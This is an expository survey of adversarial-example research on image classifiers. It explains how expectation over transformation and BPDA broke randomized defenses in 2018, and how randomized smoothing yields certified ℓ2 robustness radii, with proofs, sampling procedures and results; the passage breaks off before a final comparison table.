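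Attackers can combine BPDA with EOT when a defense is both random and non-differentiable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a defense that drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image, much as total variance minimization does. The defense's developers had attacked it by treating the whole process as the identity. The paper recommends averaging over the random choice of pixels and approximating only the reconstruction, because dropping pixels is differentiable. Dhillon and Carlini warn that attacks often do worse with BPDA than without it, because its gradient is incorrect by design.

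### Claims and results for the three random defenses

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated the non-certified defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that, in their view, were presented as secure against a white-box attacker. For CIFAR-10, they used the full test set. For ImageNet, they chose 1,000 images and a random target class for each, which makes the attack harder than aiming for any wrong class.

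The table compares their results with the developers' claims, which come from robust-ml, a public list of defenses and independent analyses. The relative ℓ2 size is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image.

| Defense | Claimed accuracy | Claimed limit | Accuracy in 2018 | Limit in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | 51% | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0% | ℓ∞ 0.031 |
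| Random resizing and padding | 86% | ℓ∞ 10/255 | 0% | ℓ∞ 0.031 |
| Input transformations | 70% | relative ℓ2 0.06 | 0% | relative ℓ2 0.01 |

The claims and the results describe slightly different systems. The 86% is for a network that also had adversarial training, and the 70% comes from Guo and colleagues' black-box test. The zero results are for the defenses without adversarial training. They are still informative because the randomness was supposed to protect an ordinary network too.

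### Stochastic activation pruning, attacked twice

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked SAP with gradients from ten draws per step. They also had to limit the size of the gradients, which exploded when the defense divided by survival probabilities close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it on ten out of ten draws, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

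These numbers come from a weaker defense than the one Dhillon and colleagues published. The original SAP averages its output over many forward passes, but Carlini's copy did not. Carlini had to double r, the number of units drawn in each layer, to keep accuracy on clean images at about 83% without averaging. In a wide layer, doubling r raises the survival probability of a unit with average activation from 63% to 86%, so the copy was considerably less random.

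Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake in 2020. When they set r to the layer's width and averaged 100 passes per prediction, the 2018 attack no longer worked, and SAP was as accurate as its developers had claimed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack reached its target class on fewer than half of the images at 0.031.

Perturbations computed on the unpruned network did better, reaching their target 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini took this as a sign that SAP behaved much like the unpruned network but made the gradients less useful to the attacker. They therefore kept the pruning on the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass, a form of BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

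The missing term in SAP's gradient may explain part of this. Averaging draws cannot recover it, so the 2018 attack would have followed a distorted direction however many draws it used. In the simplified single-unit case, removing the pruning from the backward pass gives the correct slope of 1. The distortion is also smaller at the doubled value of r, where the averaged slope for a unit of average activation is 0.69 instead of 0.42. This fits the attack's success on the copy.

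The conclusion about SAP still held, but the 2018 evidence for it was wrong, and the method that finally broke SAP was not plain EOT. In their conference talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) had conceded that they might have made mistakes and pointed to their public code. They had also reproduced each defense's original results and shown their findings to its developers. The erratum says that the error was found because both teams had published their code, and that the need for a different r should have been warning enough.

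### Random resizing and padding

EOT worked directly against random resizing. It draws new sizes and positions at each step, so it does not need to try every combination. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, or about 0.039. EOT lowered accuracy to 0.0% at the smaller limit of 0.031.

The attack also counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws, which makes the 0.0% accuracy on 1,000 images a strong result. If each adversarial image had been classified correctly on just 1% of draws, about 10% of the images would have received at least one correct answer in ten tries. The perturbations therefore worked at practically every size and position, and neither a single draw nor a vote over several would have made the defense effective at this limit.

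Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted its 21 fixed patterns. Fixed random draws had worked in Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout and in OptMargin, but those attacks could enlarge the perturbation until it also worked on new draws. When the size of the perturbation is limited, drawing new patterns at each step keeps the attack from overfitting to a particular set.

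### Input transformations and a misplaced decimal point

EOT alone also defeated Guo and colleagues' random crops. For the other four transformations, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA with the identity function. This worked even on image quilting, which replaces every pixel, because the quilted image still looks like the original. They add that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know the defender's exact implementation.

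The strongest transformation had kept more than 60% accuracy under the attacks Guo and colleagues tried at the smallest perturbation size. The new attack lowered this to 0%, but the paper gives two different sizes for the attack's perturbation. The results table lists an ℓ2 distance of 0.005, while the text gives a root-mean-square (RMS) perturbation of 0.05 and equates this with a relative size of 0.01.

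Relative size, as Guo and colleagues define it, equals the RMS perturbation divided by the RMS pixel value, which is roughly 0.5 for a typical photograph on the 0–1 scale. A relative size of 0.01 therefore corresponds to an RMS perturbation of about 0.005, as in the table, while 0.05 would correspond to a relative size of about 0.1. The 0.05 is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point. An RMS perturbation of 0.005 changes each pixel value by little more than one brightness level, and is a sixth of the size in Guo and colleagues' main comparison.

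The result also undercuts their view that randomness was particularly important. The lack of a usable gradient had protected random quilting and deterministic JPEG compression alike, and the same attack broke both.

### Seven of nine defenses, and four warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that leave an attacker without useful gradients. The gradients can be missing or wrong, as with rounding, or they can be random. They can also vanish or explode when a defense runs a long chain of computations, such as repeatedly adjusting the image to resemble the training data.

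In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at ICLR 2018, of which nine were uncertified and aimed at white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. (One version of the paper counts eight eligible defenses instead of nine, with the same seven, six and one.)

Most of the seven defenses did not rely mainly on randomness. Thermometer encoding fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean the image, fell to 9%. The attack on Defense-GAN, a similar method for MNIST, succeeded only partly, leaving 55% accuracy. PGD adversarial training was the main exception. It kept 47% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

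Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list four signs that a defense is hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more points near the image, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

None of these signs should appear if the gradient attack works properly. For instance, an iterative attack can imitate a one-step attack, and a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information. Every gradient-masking defense they knew of showed at least one of the signs, though they did not expect the list to catch every case.

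The original SAP paper contained a sign that its attack was too weak, since perturbations computed without the pruning did more damage than those computed against SAP itself. The evaluation of random resizing contained a similar sign, because the C&W attack failed on most images even though it has no limit on perturbation size. The gradients were usable in that case, but the attack had optimized against too few resizing patterns.

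The talk also advises evaluators to run attacks for hundreds or thousands of steps, check that accuracy keeps falling as the perturbation limit grows, and try attacks that use no gradients. It describes the aim of an evaluation as trying, and failing, to show that the defense is wrong.

### What the attacks refuted

The attacks showed that, contrary to earlier hopes, an attacker can find a reliable perturbation without predicting the random values. For random resizing and random crops, knowing the distribution of those values was enough. Stochastic gradients increased the computation needed for each step of the attack, by a factor of ten for SAP, but they did not remove the adversarial examples of the average classifier F. Because F is a fixed function that anyone with the model can estimate, randomness cannot prevent an attacker from finding those examples.

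How far the average classifier's adversarial examples are from the original image depends on the defense. Enlarging an image by up to 10% and shifting it barely changes the network's input, so the average over such changes unsurprisingly had adversarial examples within the usual limit. With dropout, attackers needed perturbations five times as large on CIFAR-10, and RSE kept some accuracy against attacks that used averaged gradients. In both cases, the average classifier itself seems to have been harder to fool, which is a separate benefit from unpredictability.

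Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues concluded more broadly that defenses based on randomly transforming the input are not secure. Their experiments do not establish this for every transformation. They note that EOT must fail if the transformations are too drastic, such as replacing every pixel with a random value. That would leave nothing to classify, but a wide range of transformations lies between this and a slight change of size. Noise strong enough to limit the attacker, yet weak enough for a suitably trained network to classify the image, would fall within that range.

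Attacks could not settle whether such noise exists. One successful attack can refute a defense, but a defender must rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner acknowledged this asymmetry and left two ICLR papers with provable guarantees out of their study, though neither paper used a vote over random noise.

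## From a noisy vote to a proved radius, 2018 and 2019

In February 2018, the month of the attacks on the ICLR defenses, a team at Columbia University published a guarantee for classifiers that average their predictions over random noise. Another team proved a stronger guarantee that September. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the strongest guarantee possible for Gaussian noise using only the vote's frequencies. The defense still added noise and took a vote, but each image now came with a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the vote's result provably stays the same.

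### Two loose bounds

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed from a theory about protecting databases. A random procedure is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. The team treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. Let A(x) be the score of a class on one noisy pass. For every perturbed image x′ within a chosen distance of x,

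E[A(x)] ≤ e^β · E[A(x′)] + γ

The numbers β and γ depend on the noise level and the chosen distance, and the inequality also holds with x and x′ swapped. If the top class's average score is far enough above the others, no perturbation of that size can change which class scores highest.

The guarantee still holds after any further computation on the noisy values, so the team could put a small noisy network in front of a ready-made Inception-v3. On ImageNet, they reached a certified accuracy of 59% for ℓ2 perturbations below 0.09. A version with more noise reached 40% for perturbations up to 0.2. Accuracy on clean images fell from 77.5% to 68.3% with the first version and to 57.7% with the noisier one.

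Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, instead used Rényi divergence, a measure from information theory of how much two probability distributions differ. For Gaussian noise centred on the images x and x′, this divergence is proportional to the squared distance between them, and running a classifier on the noisy images cannot increase it. The team calculated the smallest divergence that could change the most frequent class. A perturbation that produces less divergence than this cannot change the vote.

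They also trained the network to give similar outputs for clean and noisy copies of an image. On MNIST, they certified at least 51% accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations below 1.4. On CIFAR-10, they certified 65.6% at a size of 0.14, compared with 58.7% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

Both bounds are loose, so the vote always withstands larger perturbations than they certify. In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's ℓ2 bound is tighter.

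### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Cohen and colleagues start with any base classifier f and define the smoothed classifier g by

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) stands for independent Gaussian noise on each of the d values, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The definition uses exact probabilities, not counts from a particular set of draws, so g always gives the same answer for the same image.

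Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. The theorem states that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If f returns the top class on 90% of draws and σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

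The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and design and can even be random. Other certification methods of the time had to analyse the network's internal structure, and none had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. The proof also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which matters because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network.

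A higher noise level increases R directly but usually lowers p_A, because noisier images are harder to classify. R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach every point in the input space, so f can return one class with probability 1 only if it returns that class almost everywhere.

### Proof for two classes

Suppose that the only classes are A and B and that f returns A with probability p_A > ½ when the noise is centred on x. An attacker adds δ, which moves the centre of the noise to x + δ. The proof must show that f still returns A more than half the time, using no other information about f. It works as follows:

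1. Consider every classifier that returns A with probability p_A around x, and look for the one that returns A least often around x + δ. If even this worst case returns A more than half the time, then f does too.
2. Compare the two noise distributions at a point z. The density of the shifted noise, divided by the density of the original noise, is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ.
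3. Choose the region in which the worst classifier returns A. It must have probability p_A under the original noise and as little probability as possible under the shifted noise, so it should contain the points with the smallest ratios. Exchanging some of them for points with larger ratios, while keeping the original probability the same, can only raise the shifted probability. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 for statistical tests. The resulting region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and this boundary is at right angles to δ.
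4. Find the position of the boundary. The noise has standard deviation σ along any direction, so the half-space has probability p_A if its boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ.
5. Move the centre of the noise by δ. The centre is now closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the worst classifier returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
6. Solve for the length of δ. The probability in step 5 is greater than ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

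In the example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, A still gets at least 68% of the draws after a perturbation of length 0.2, and at least 53% after one of length 0.3. At length 0.32, A's share falls to half in the worst case.

Statistical testing gives another way to understand the result. If a small perturbation δ could sharply change how often f returns A, then f would be a good test of whether the noise in a single noisy image was centred on x or on x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma limits how good any such test can be. When δ is short compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that no test, including f, can distinguish them well.

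With more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues apply the same argument to the top class and to each competitor. The top class keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and no other class exceeds Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). These limits meet when ‖δ‖ = R. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.51σ, so the top class does not need a majority.

### What tightness means

The half-space in the proof is a possible base classifier. It returns A with probability exactly p_A around x, and a perturbation slightly longer than R in the right direction changes the vote. Since f might be this half-space, no one can certify a radius larger than R from p_A and p_B alone. Cohen and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists for every perturbation longer than R, so the perturbations one can certify from these two probabilities form exactly an ℓ2 ball. The shape is a ball because the Gaussian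 noise has the same distribution in every direction.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. Ford and colleagues used the same formula for linear classifiers, with an error rate of μ = 1 − p_A. They applied it to the original network, which requires assuming that its boundary is nearly flat. The theorem applies to the smoothed classifier and needs no such assumption, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

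A particular smoothed classifier can still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example with a one-dimensional input x and σ = 1, where f returns B when x is between −0.66 and 0.66, and A everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input lands in this interval 49% of the time, so p_A = 0.51 and the certified radius is only 0.025. Moving x in either direction makes the noisy input land there less often, so no perturbation can change g's answer from A. The certified radius is small because it depends only on the two class probabilities at x = 0, and a different classifier with the same probabilities could have a boundary just beyond that radius.

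Real networks lie between these cases. On ImageNet, the team's own attack on a smoothed classifier usually failed even at 1.5 times the certified radius.

### A second proof, and how loose the earlier bounds were

Cohen and colleagues note that two later papers, by Levine and colleagues and by Salman and colleagues, proved a more general result. Let H(x) be the average score, between 0 and 1, that f gives to one class under Gaussian noise centred on x. Moving x by δ changes Φ⁻¹(H(x)) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. This value starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) for the top class and Φ⁻¹(p_B) for the runner-up. Even if the first falls and the second rises by the full ‖δ‖/σ, they meet only when ‖δ‖ reaches R. The general result also covers classifiers that average class probabilities instead of counting votes.

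The lecture notes *Lecture 14* (2019) prove this by calculating the maximum slope of H at a point where its value is p. A half-space is again the steepest case. H can change by at most 0.40/σ per unit of distance when p = 0.5, by 0.18/σ when p = 0.9 and by 0.03/σ when p = 0.99. A confident vote therefore changes slowly at first, and Φ⁻¹ accounts for this. A bound that used the steepest slope, 0.40/σ, everywhere could certify at most 1.25σ for two classes, even if every possible draw returned the same class.

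The table compares the three ℓ2 guarantees for two classes, with radii in multiples of σ. The earlier bounds use the formulas that Cohen and colleagues derive for them, with a misprinted exponent in the divergence formula corrected here.

| p_A | Differential privacy (PixelDP) | Rényi divergence | Neyman–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.57 | 2.58 | 3.09 |

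The PixelDP bound stops growing at about 0.57σ, however confident the vote is, because it relies on a standard formula for private Gaussian noise that is valid only for β up to 1. The divergence bound keeps growing and reaches about four-fifths of the best possible radius in all three rows. *Lecture 14* describes both earlier bounds as essentially certifying a constant radius at p_A = 1, which is true only of PixelDP. The divergence bound's remaining looseness probably comes from summarizing the difference between two noise distributions in a single number, while the Neyman–Pearson argument compares their densities at every point.

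### Estimating the radius from samples

Neither p_A nor g(x) can be computed exactly when f is a neural network, because that would require adding up the network's answers over all possible noise. Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their certification procedure takes an image, a noise level and a failure probability α, which they usually set to 0.001:

1. Run f on n₀ = 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as a guess for the top class.
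2. Run f on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the guessed class.
3. Use this count to calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the lower bound is greater than ½, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second set of draws is needed because the class that leads in a small sample may do so partly by luck, and estimating its frequency from the same draws would tend to overstate it. A wrong guess in step 1 rarely leads to a false certificate, because the guessed class will rarely get a lower bound above ½ in step 3.

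The bound in step 3 is the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval. If k of the n draws return the guessed class, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or more such draws is α. Any smaller p would make a count that high less likely. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it remains valid when nearly all the draws agree.

The procedure assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one runner-up, so it sets p_B = 1 − p_A rather than estimating p_B separately. It therefore abstains whenever the top class has less than half the draws, even where the full formula would give a positive radius. Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining draws usually do go mostly to one class, so the simplification makes little difference.

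For any f, the probability that the procedure returns a radius within which g's answer can change is at most α. This uncertainty comes entirely from the sampling, since the theorem itself has no failure probability. Lecuyer and colleagues make the same point about PixelDP and add that an attacker could increase the chance of a false certificate only by submitting the same image many times or by controlling the random numbers.

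### How many draws a large radius needs

When all n draws return the same class, the lower bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = α. The largest radius the procedure can certify is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The table gives this limit for α = 0.001.

| Draws, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 50 | 0.871 | 1.13σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
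| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With ten unanimous draws, the largest radius the procedure can certify is close to zero, and with nine it has to abstain. A hundred unanimous draws raise this limit to 1.50σ, but going from 100,000 to a million adds only about 0.5σ. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 draws, but the formula gives about 220,000. The limit applies even if f returns the same class everywhere, which makes the true radius infinite.

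The sample size matters much less when the vote is not close to unanimous. In the example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the exact radius is 0.320. If 90% of 100,000 draws return the top class, the procedure certifies 0.316. With 1,000 draws it certifies about 0.28. Large samples mainly help with images that the network nearly always classifies correctly under noise, because going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds more than half of σ to the radius.

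Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed only about 300 draws to certify a prediction. Their radius hardly grows once p_A is above 0.99, so more precise estimates would have helped little.

### Prediction without a certificate

A system that needs only a predicted class can use far fewer draws. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues runs f on n noisy copies and compares the counts of the two most frequent classes. If the difference could plausibly come from flips of a fair coin, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, it returns the class with more votes. The probability of returning a class other than g(x) is again at most α. With α = 0.001 and 100 draws split between two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes to be returned.

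On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. It returned the correct class for 65%, 68% and 69% of images respectively. Most of the images it abstained on with 100 draws were ones g gets wrong anyway, so the smaller sample reduced accuracy only slightly. Predicting an image's class with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds, while certifying an image took 110 seconds.

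An attacker can make the prediction procedure abstain without breaking the guarantee. The theorem ensures that g's answer stays the same inside the certified radius, but the top class's lead may become too small for a limited sample to detect. In the example with a radius of 0.32, a perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the top class to 53% of draws. With 100 draws, the procedure would then abstain more than 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one could instead certify a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a specified lead.

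### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f usually classifies noisy images correctly. An ordinary ImageNet network is unlikely to do so, because the noisy images look very different from those in its training set. With σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet image has a typical length of 97, about a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify.

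Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images, as Lecuyer and colleagues had done. They added fresh Gaussian noise to each training image, with the same σ as at test time, and trained the network to return the original label. They justified this with Jensen's inequality, as Liu and colleagues had done for random self-ensemble (RSE). They needed the inequality only to explain why the vote is accurate, because their robustness guarantee comes from the theorem.

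Training with a different noise level lowered certified accuracy. Too little noise in training seemed to do more damage than too much. Lecuyer and colleagues also trained without noise and found certified accuracy close to zero.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, each at a different noise level, and used each one to certify 500 test images. The table gives the share of images that each smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Standard accuracy is the share labelled correctly, with no requirement on the radius.

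| σ | Standard accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel value by its full range of 255 brightness levels, 100 values by about 25 levels or 1,000 values by about 8. The 49% was measured on 500 images, so its sampling error is about ±4 percentage points.

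The sudden drops to zero occur because 100,000 draws can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.50 and 3.81 for σ = 1.00. The paper's summary of its results therefore contains a mistake. It lists σ = 0.50 and a standard accuracy of 57% next to the 19% at radius 2.0, but the network with σ = 0.50 cannot certify any image at that radius. In the detailed results, the 19% belongs to the network with σ = 1.00, whose standard accuracy is 44%.

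No single classifier has the best accuracy at every radius, so a defender has to choose in advance between high accuracy at small radii and some protection at larger ones. For example, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 makes it possible to certify radii above 0.95, but lowers standard accuracy by 23 percentage points and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 11 points.

Part of the improvement over earlier work came from the theorem alone. When the team applied all three bounds to the same ImageNet network with σ = 0.25, its own bound gave the highest certified accuracy. That bound also certified far larger perturbations than Lecuyer and colleagues had reported, although the two teams used different networks and training methods.

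On CIFAR-10, where other certification methods were practical, smoothing's best certified accuracy was 61% at radius 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. The strongest alternative was a method by Wong and colleagues that trains a network so that one can bound its outputs layer by layer. Smoothing with a 110-layer network did better at every radius. With the same small network that Wong's method used, it did better at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the training in Wong's method, which restricts the network so heavily that many of its weights become zero. Smoothing lets f use its full capacity, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, while the guarantee from Wong's method is certain.

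Cohen and colleagues argue that the guarantee is no less valuable for larger images, even though the formula for R does not contain the number of pixels. They compare an image with a version of twice the width and height. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the larger image can take twice the noise without becoming harder to classify, and its certified radius doubles. A visible pattern also has twice the ℓ2 length when it covers four times as many pixels, so the protection against that pattern stays the same.

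### The predecessors

Smoothing was already in use before 2019. Cohen and colleagues name Cao and Gong's region-based classification and Liu and colleagues' RSE as similar techniques proposed earlier as heuristic defenses. They credit Lecuyer and colleagues with turning smoothing into a provable defense and describe their own analysis as the first tight one. They chose the name "randomized smoothing" instead of PixelDP because their proof no longer involves differential privacy.

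Lecuyer and colleagues had already described randomized defenses as the closest work to their own. In their view, the earlier methods lacked a theory of where to add noise, how much to add and what protection to expect. They thought some of these defenses had failed because they used too little noise. They criticized RSE instead for adding noise before every convolution, when the right amount in one place is enough for a guarantee.

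## Why the guarantee holds where the earlier defenses failed

Randomized smoothing uses random changes to the image and a vote, the same ingredients as the defenses that attackers had broken. It withstands a white-box attacker because its guarantee concerns the average over all possible noise, and because its noise is wide enough that a small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy images. Random resizing lacked this second property, and the region vote used far too little noise. Random self-ensemble (RSE) used enough, but its developers did not derive a guarantee from it.

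### A fixed function instead of a hidden draw

The ICLR defenses relied on the attacker not knowing which random values would be drawn. The definition of the smoothed classifier g averages over all possible noise, so its output doesn't depend on any particular draw. The theorem compares g(x) with g(x + δ), so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about g and has unlimited computing power.

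A real system has to estimate g from samples, and the defender must draw the noise for them after the attacker has chosen the image. If the system used the same 100,000 noise vectors for every image and the attacker knew them, it would be a different classifier, an average over those fixed vectors, which the theorem does not cover. Once the attacker has submitted the image, the defender could publish the noise vectors without weakening the image's certificate.

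Gaussian smoothing limits how quickly the classes' shares of the vote can change as the input changes. Averaging to estimate a fixed function is not enough without this limit. The region vote does that too, and OptMargin still produced small perturbations that changed its answer. With Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.2 can reduce the top class's share to 97% at worst. With the region vote's noise on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of the same length could in principle reduce a share of 100% to almost zero.

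### How much two noisy images overlap

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) extend the worst-case argument from Cohen and colleagues' proof to any kind of randomness. They rank the possible noisy images by the ratio of their probability under x to their probability under x + δ. The worst-case classifier returns class A for the highest-ranked images, until their total probability under x reaches p_A. The total probability of those same images under x + δ is the lowest probability that class A can have there.

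A simpler bound uses only the overlap, the total probability that the two distributions have in common. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no noisy image can come from both. Class A's share of the vote is still at least p_A − (1 − overlap), so this bound guarantees its majority as long as the overlap is greater than 3/2 − p_A. Even when the original vote is unanimous (p_A = 1), the overlap must exceed one half. For Gaussian noise the overlap is 2Φ(−‖δ‖/2σ), so this bound can certify radii up to 1.35σ. The full theorem certifies larger radii because it also uses how the two densities compare at each point.

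One can apply these results to the published settings of three older defenses. The calculations that follow are not in the original papers.

### Random resizing has almost no overlap

Random resizing and padding turns an image into one of 12,528 possible versions. Resizing is linear, so when x and x + δ are given the same size and position, their versions differ by a resized copy of δ. Versions with different sizes or positions could match only by coincidence. The two images therefore generally have no versions in common.

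With no overlap, the guaranteed share is zero. A classifier could be right on all 12,528 versions of x and wrong on all 12,528 versions of x + δ, even if δ changes only one colour value by one brightness level. The overlap is also small when δ shifts the image sideways, although the defense itself moves images around. If the image has a blank border and all sizes are equally likely, a one-pixel shift leaves an overlap of about 3%, because the shift remains a whole number of pixels after resizing only when the random size is the original 299.

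This does not prove that random resizing fails. A particular network's answers might change slowly enough with the input to make it robust, but the proof would have to rest on the network's own properties, because the randomness contributes nothing to it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) showed that the networks it attacked were not robust. The same reasoning applies to random crops and to stochastic activation pruning, where the random outcomes are sets of pruned activations instead of images.

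Total variance minimization comes closer to a guarantee because it discards each colour value with probability one half. If an attacker changes k values, the overlap is the probability that the defense discards all of them, which is 2⁻ᵏ. For a single changed value the overlap is exactly one half, and certifying even a unanimous vote requires more than that. If the defense kept only 10% of the values, the overlap would be 0.9ᵏ, enough to certify a unanimous vote against changes to any six values.

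### Uniform noise in the region vote

The region vote adds uniform noise between −r and r to every value, so the noisy versions of x fill a cube with sides of length 2r. Changing value i by δᵢ moves the cube by that amount in one direction. The share of the cube that still overlaps the original is

(1 − |δ₁|/2r) · (1 − |δ₂|/2r) · … · (1 − |δ_d|/2r)

provided that no δᵢ exceeds 2r. This product is never smaller than 1 − ‖δ‖₁/2r, where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of all the changes, and it equals that amount when the attacker changes only one value. Setting this smallest overlap equal to 3/2 − p_A gives the ℓ1 radius

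R = 2r(p_A − ½)

Lee and colleagues prove this formula and show that the radius is the largest possible when only p_A is known. The radius cannot exceed r, even if the vote is unanimous. For Cao and Gong's CIFAR-10 setting of r = 0.02, the best possible certificate therefore covers changing a single colour value by 5 brightness levels out of 255, or several values by smaller amounts that add up to the same total.

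Real attacks make small changes to many values at once, which almost eliminates the overlap. In Cao and Gong's tests, the targeted C&W ℓ∞ attack needed a maximum change of 0.007 on average to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.007 multiplies the overlap by 0.825 for each value, leaving about 10⁻²⁵⁷ of it. Lee and colleagues also give an ℓ∞ radius for uniform noise, 2r − 2r(1.5 − p_A)^(1/d). For a unanimous vote at r = 0.02, this radius is 0.000009, less than 1/400 of one brightness level.

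The cube's sharp edges partly explain why the certified radius is so small. With the 1,000 draws that Cao and Gong used, uniform noise certifies an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.0005, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, about 0.012, would certify up to 0.028. But even 0.028 is far below the average C&W perturbation of 0.19, so changing the shape of the noise without adding more of it would not have produced a useful guarantee.

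Clipping also complicates the guarantee. Cao and Gong sampled only valid images, so they cut off the cube wherever it extended below 0 or above 1. The noise then depends on the image, and the formula no longer holds exactly for pixel values within r of 0 or 1. In MNIST images, for example, most pixels are black, and the noise on a black pixel covers only the range from 0 to r. Raising the pixel by δᵢ extends the top of this range to r + δᵢ. If the attacker spreads the change thinly over many black pixels, the worst-case classifier loses its majority at a total change of r · ln(2p_A). For a unanimous vote, this is 0.69r, compared with r without clipping.

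A defender can avoid this by adding the full noise first and clipping afterwards. Clipping then counts as the first step of the base classifier f, and the guarantee holds for any f. Cohen and colleagues treat the usual rescaling of colour values the same way, as the first layer of f.

### Large uniform noise does work

Lee and colleagues called the certificate for uniform noise inadequate because it can never exceed r. A year later, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) made r much larger and trained the network on the noise, which gave the best ℓ1 certificates of the time. The table compares the new method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of the previous best method, which used Laplace noise.

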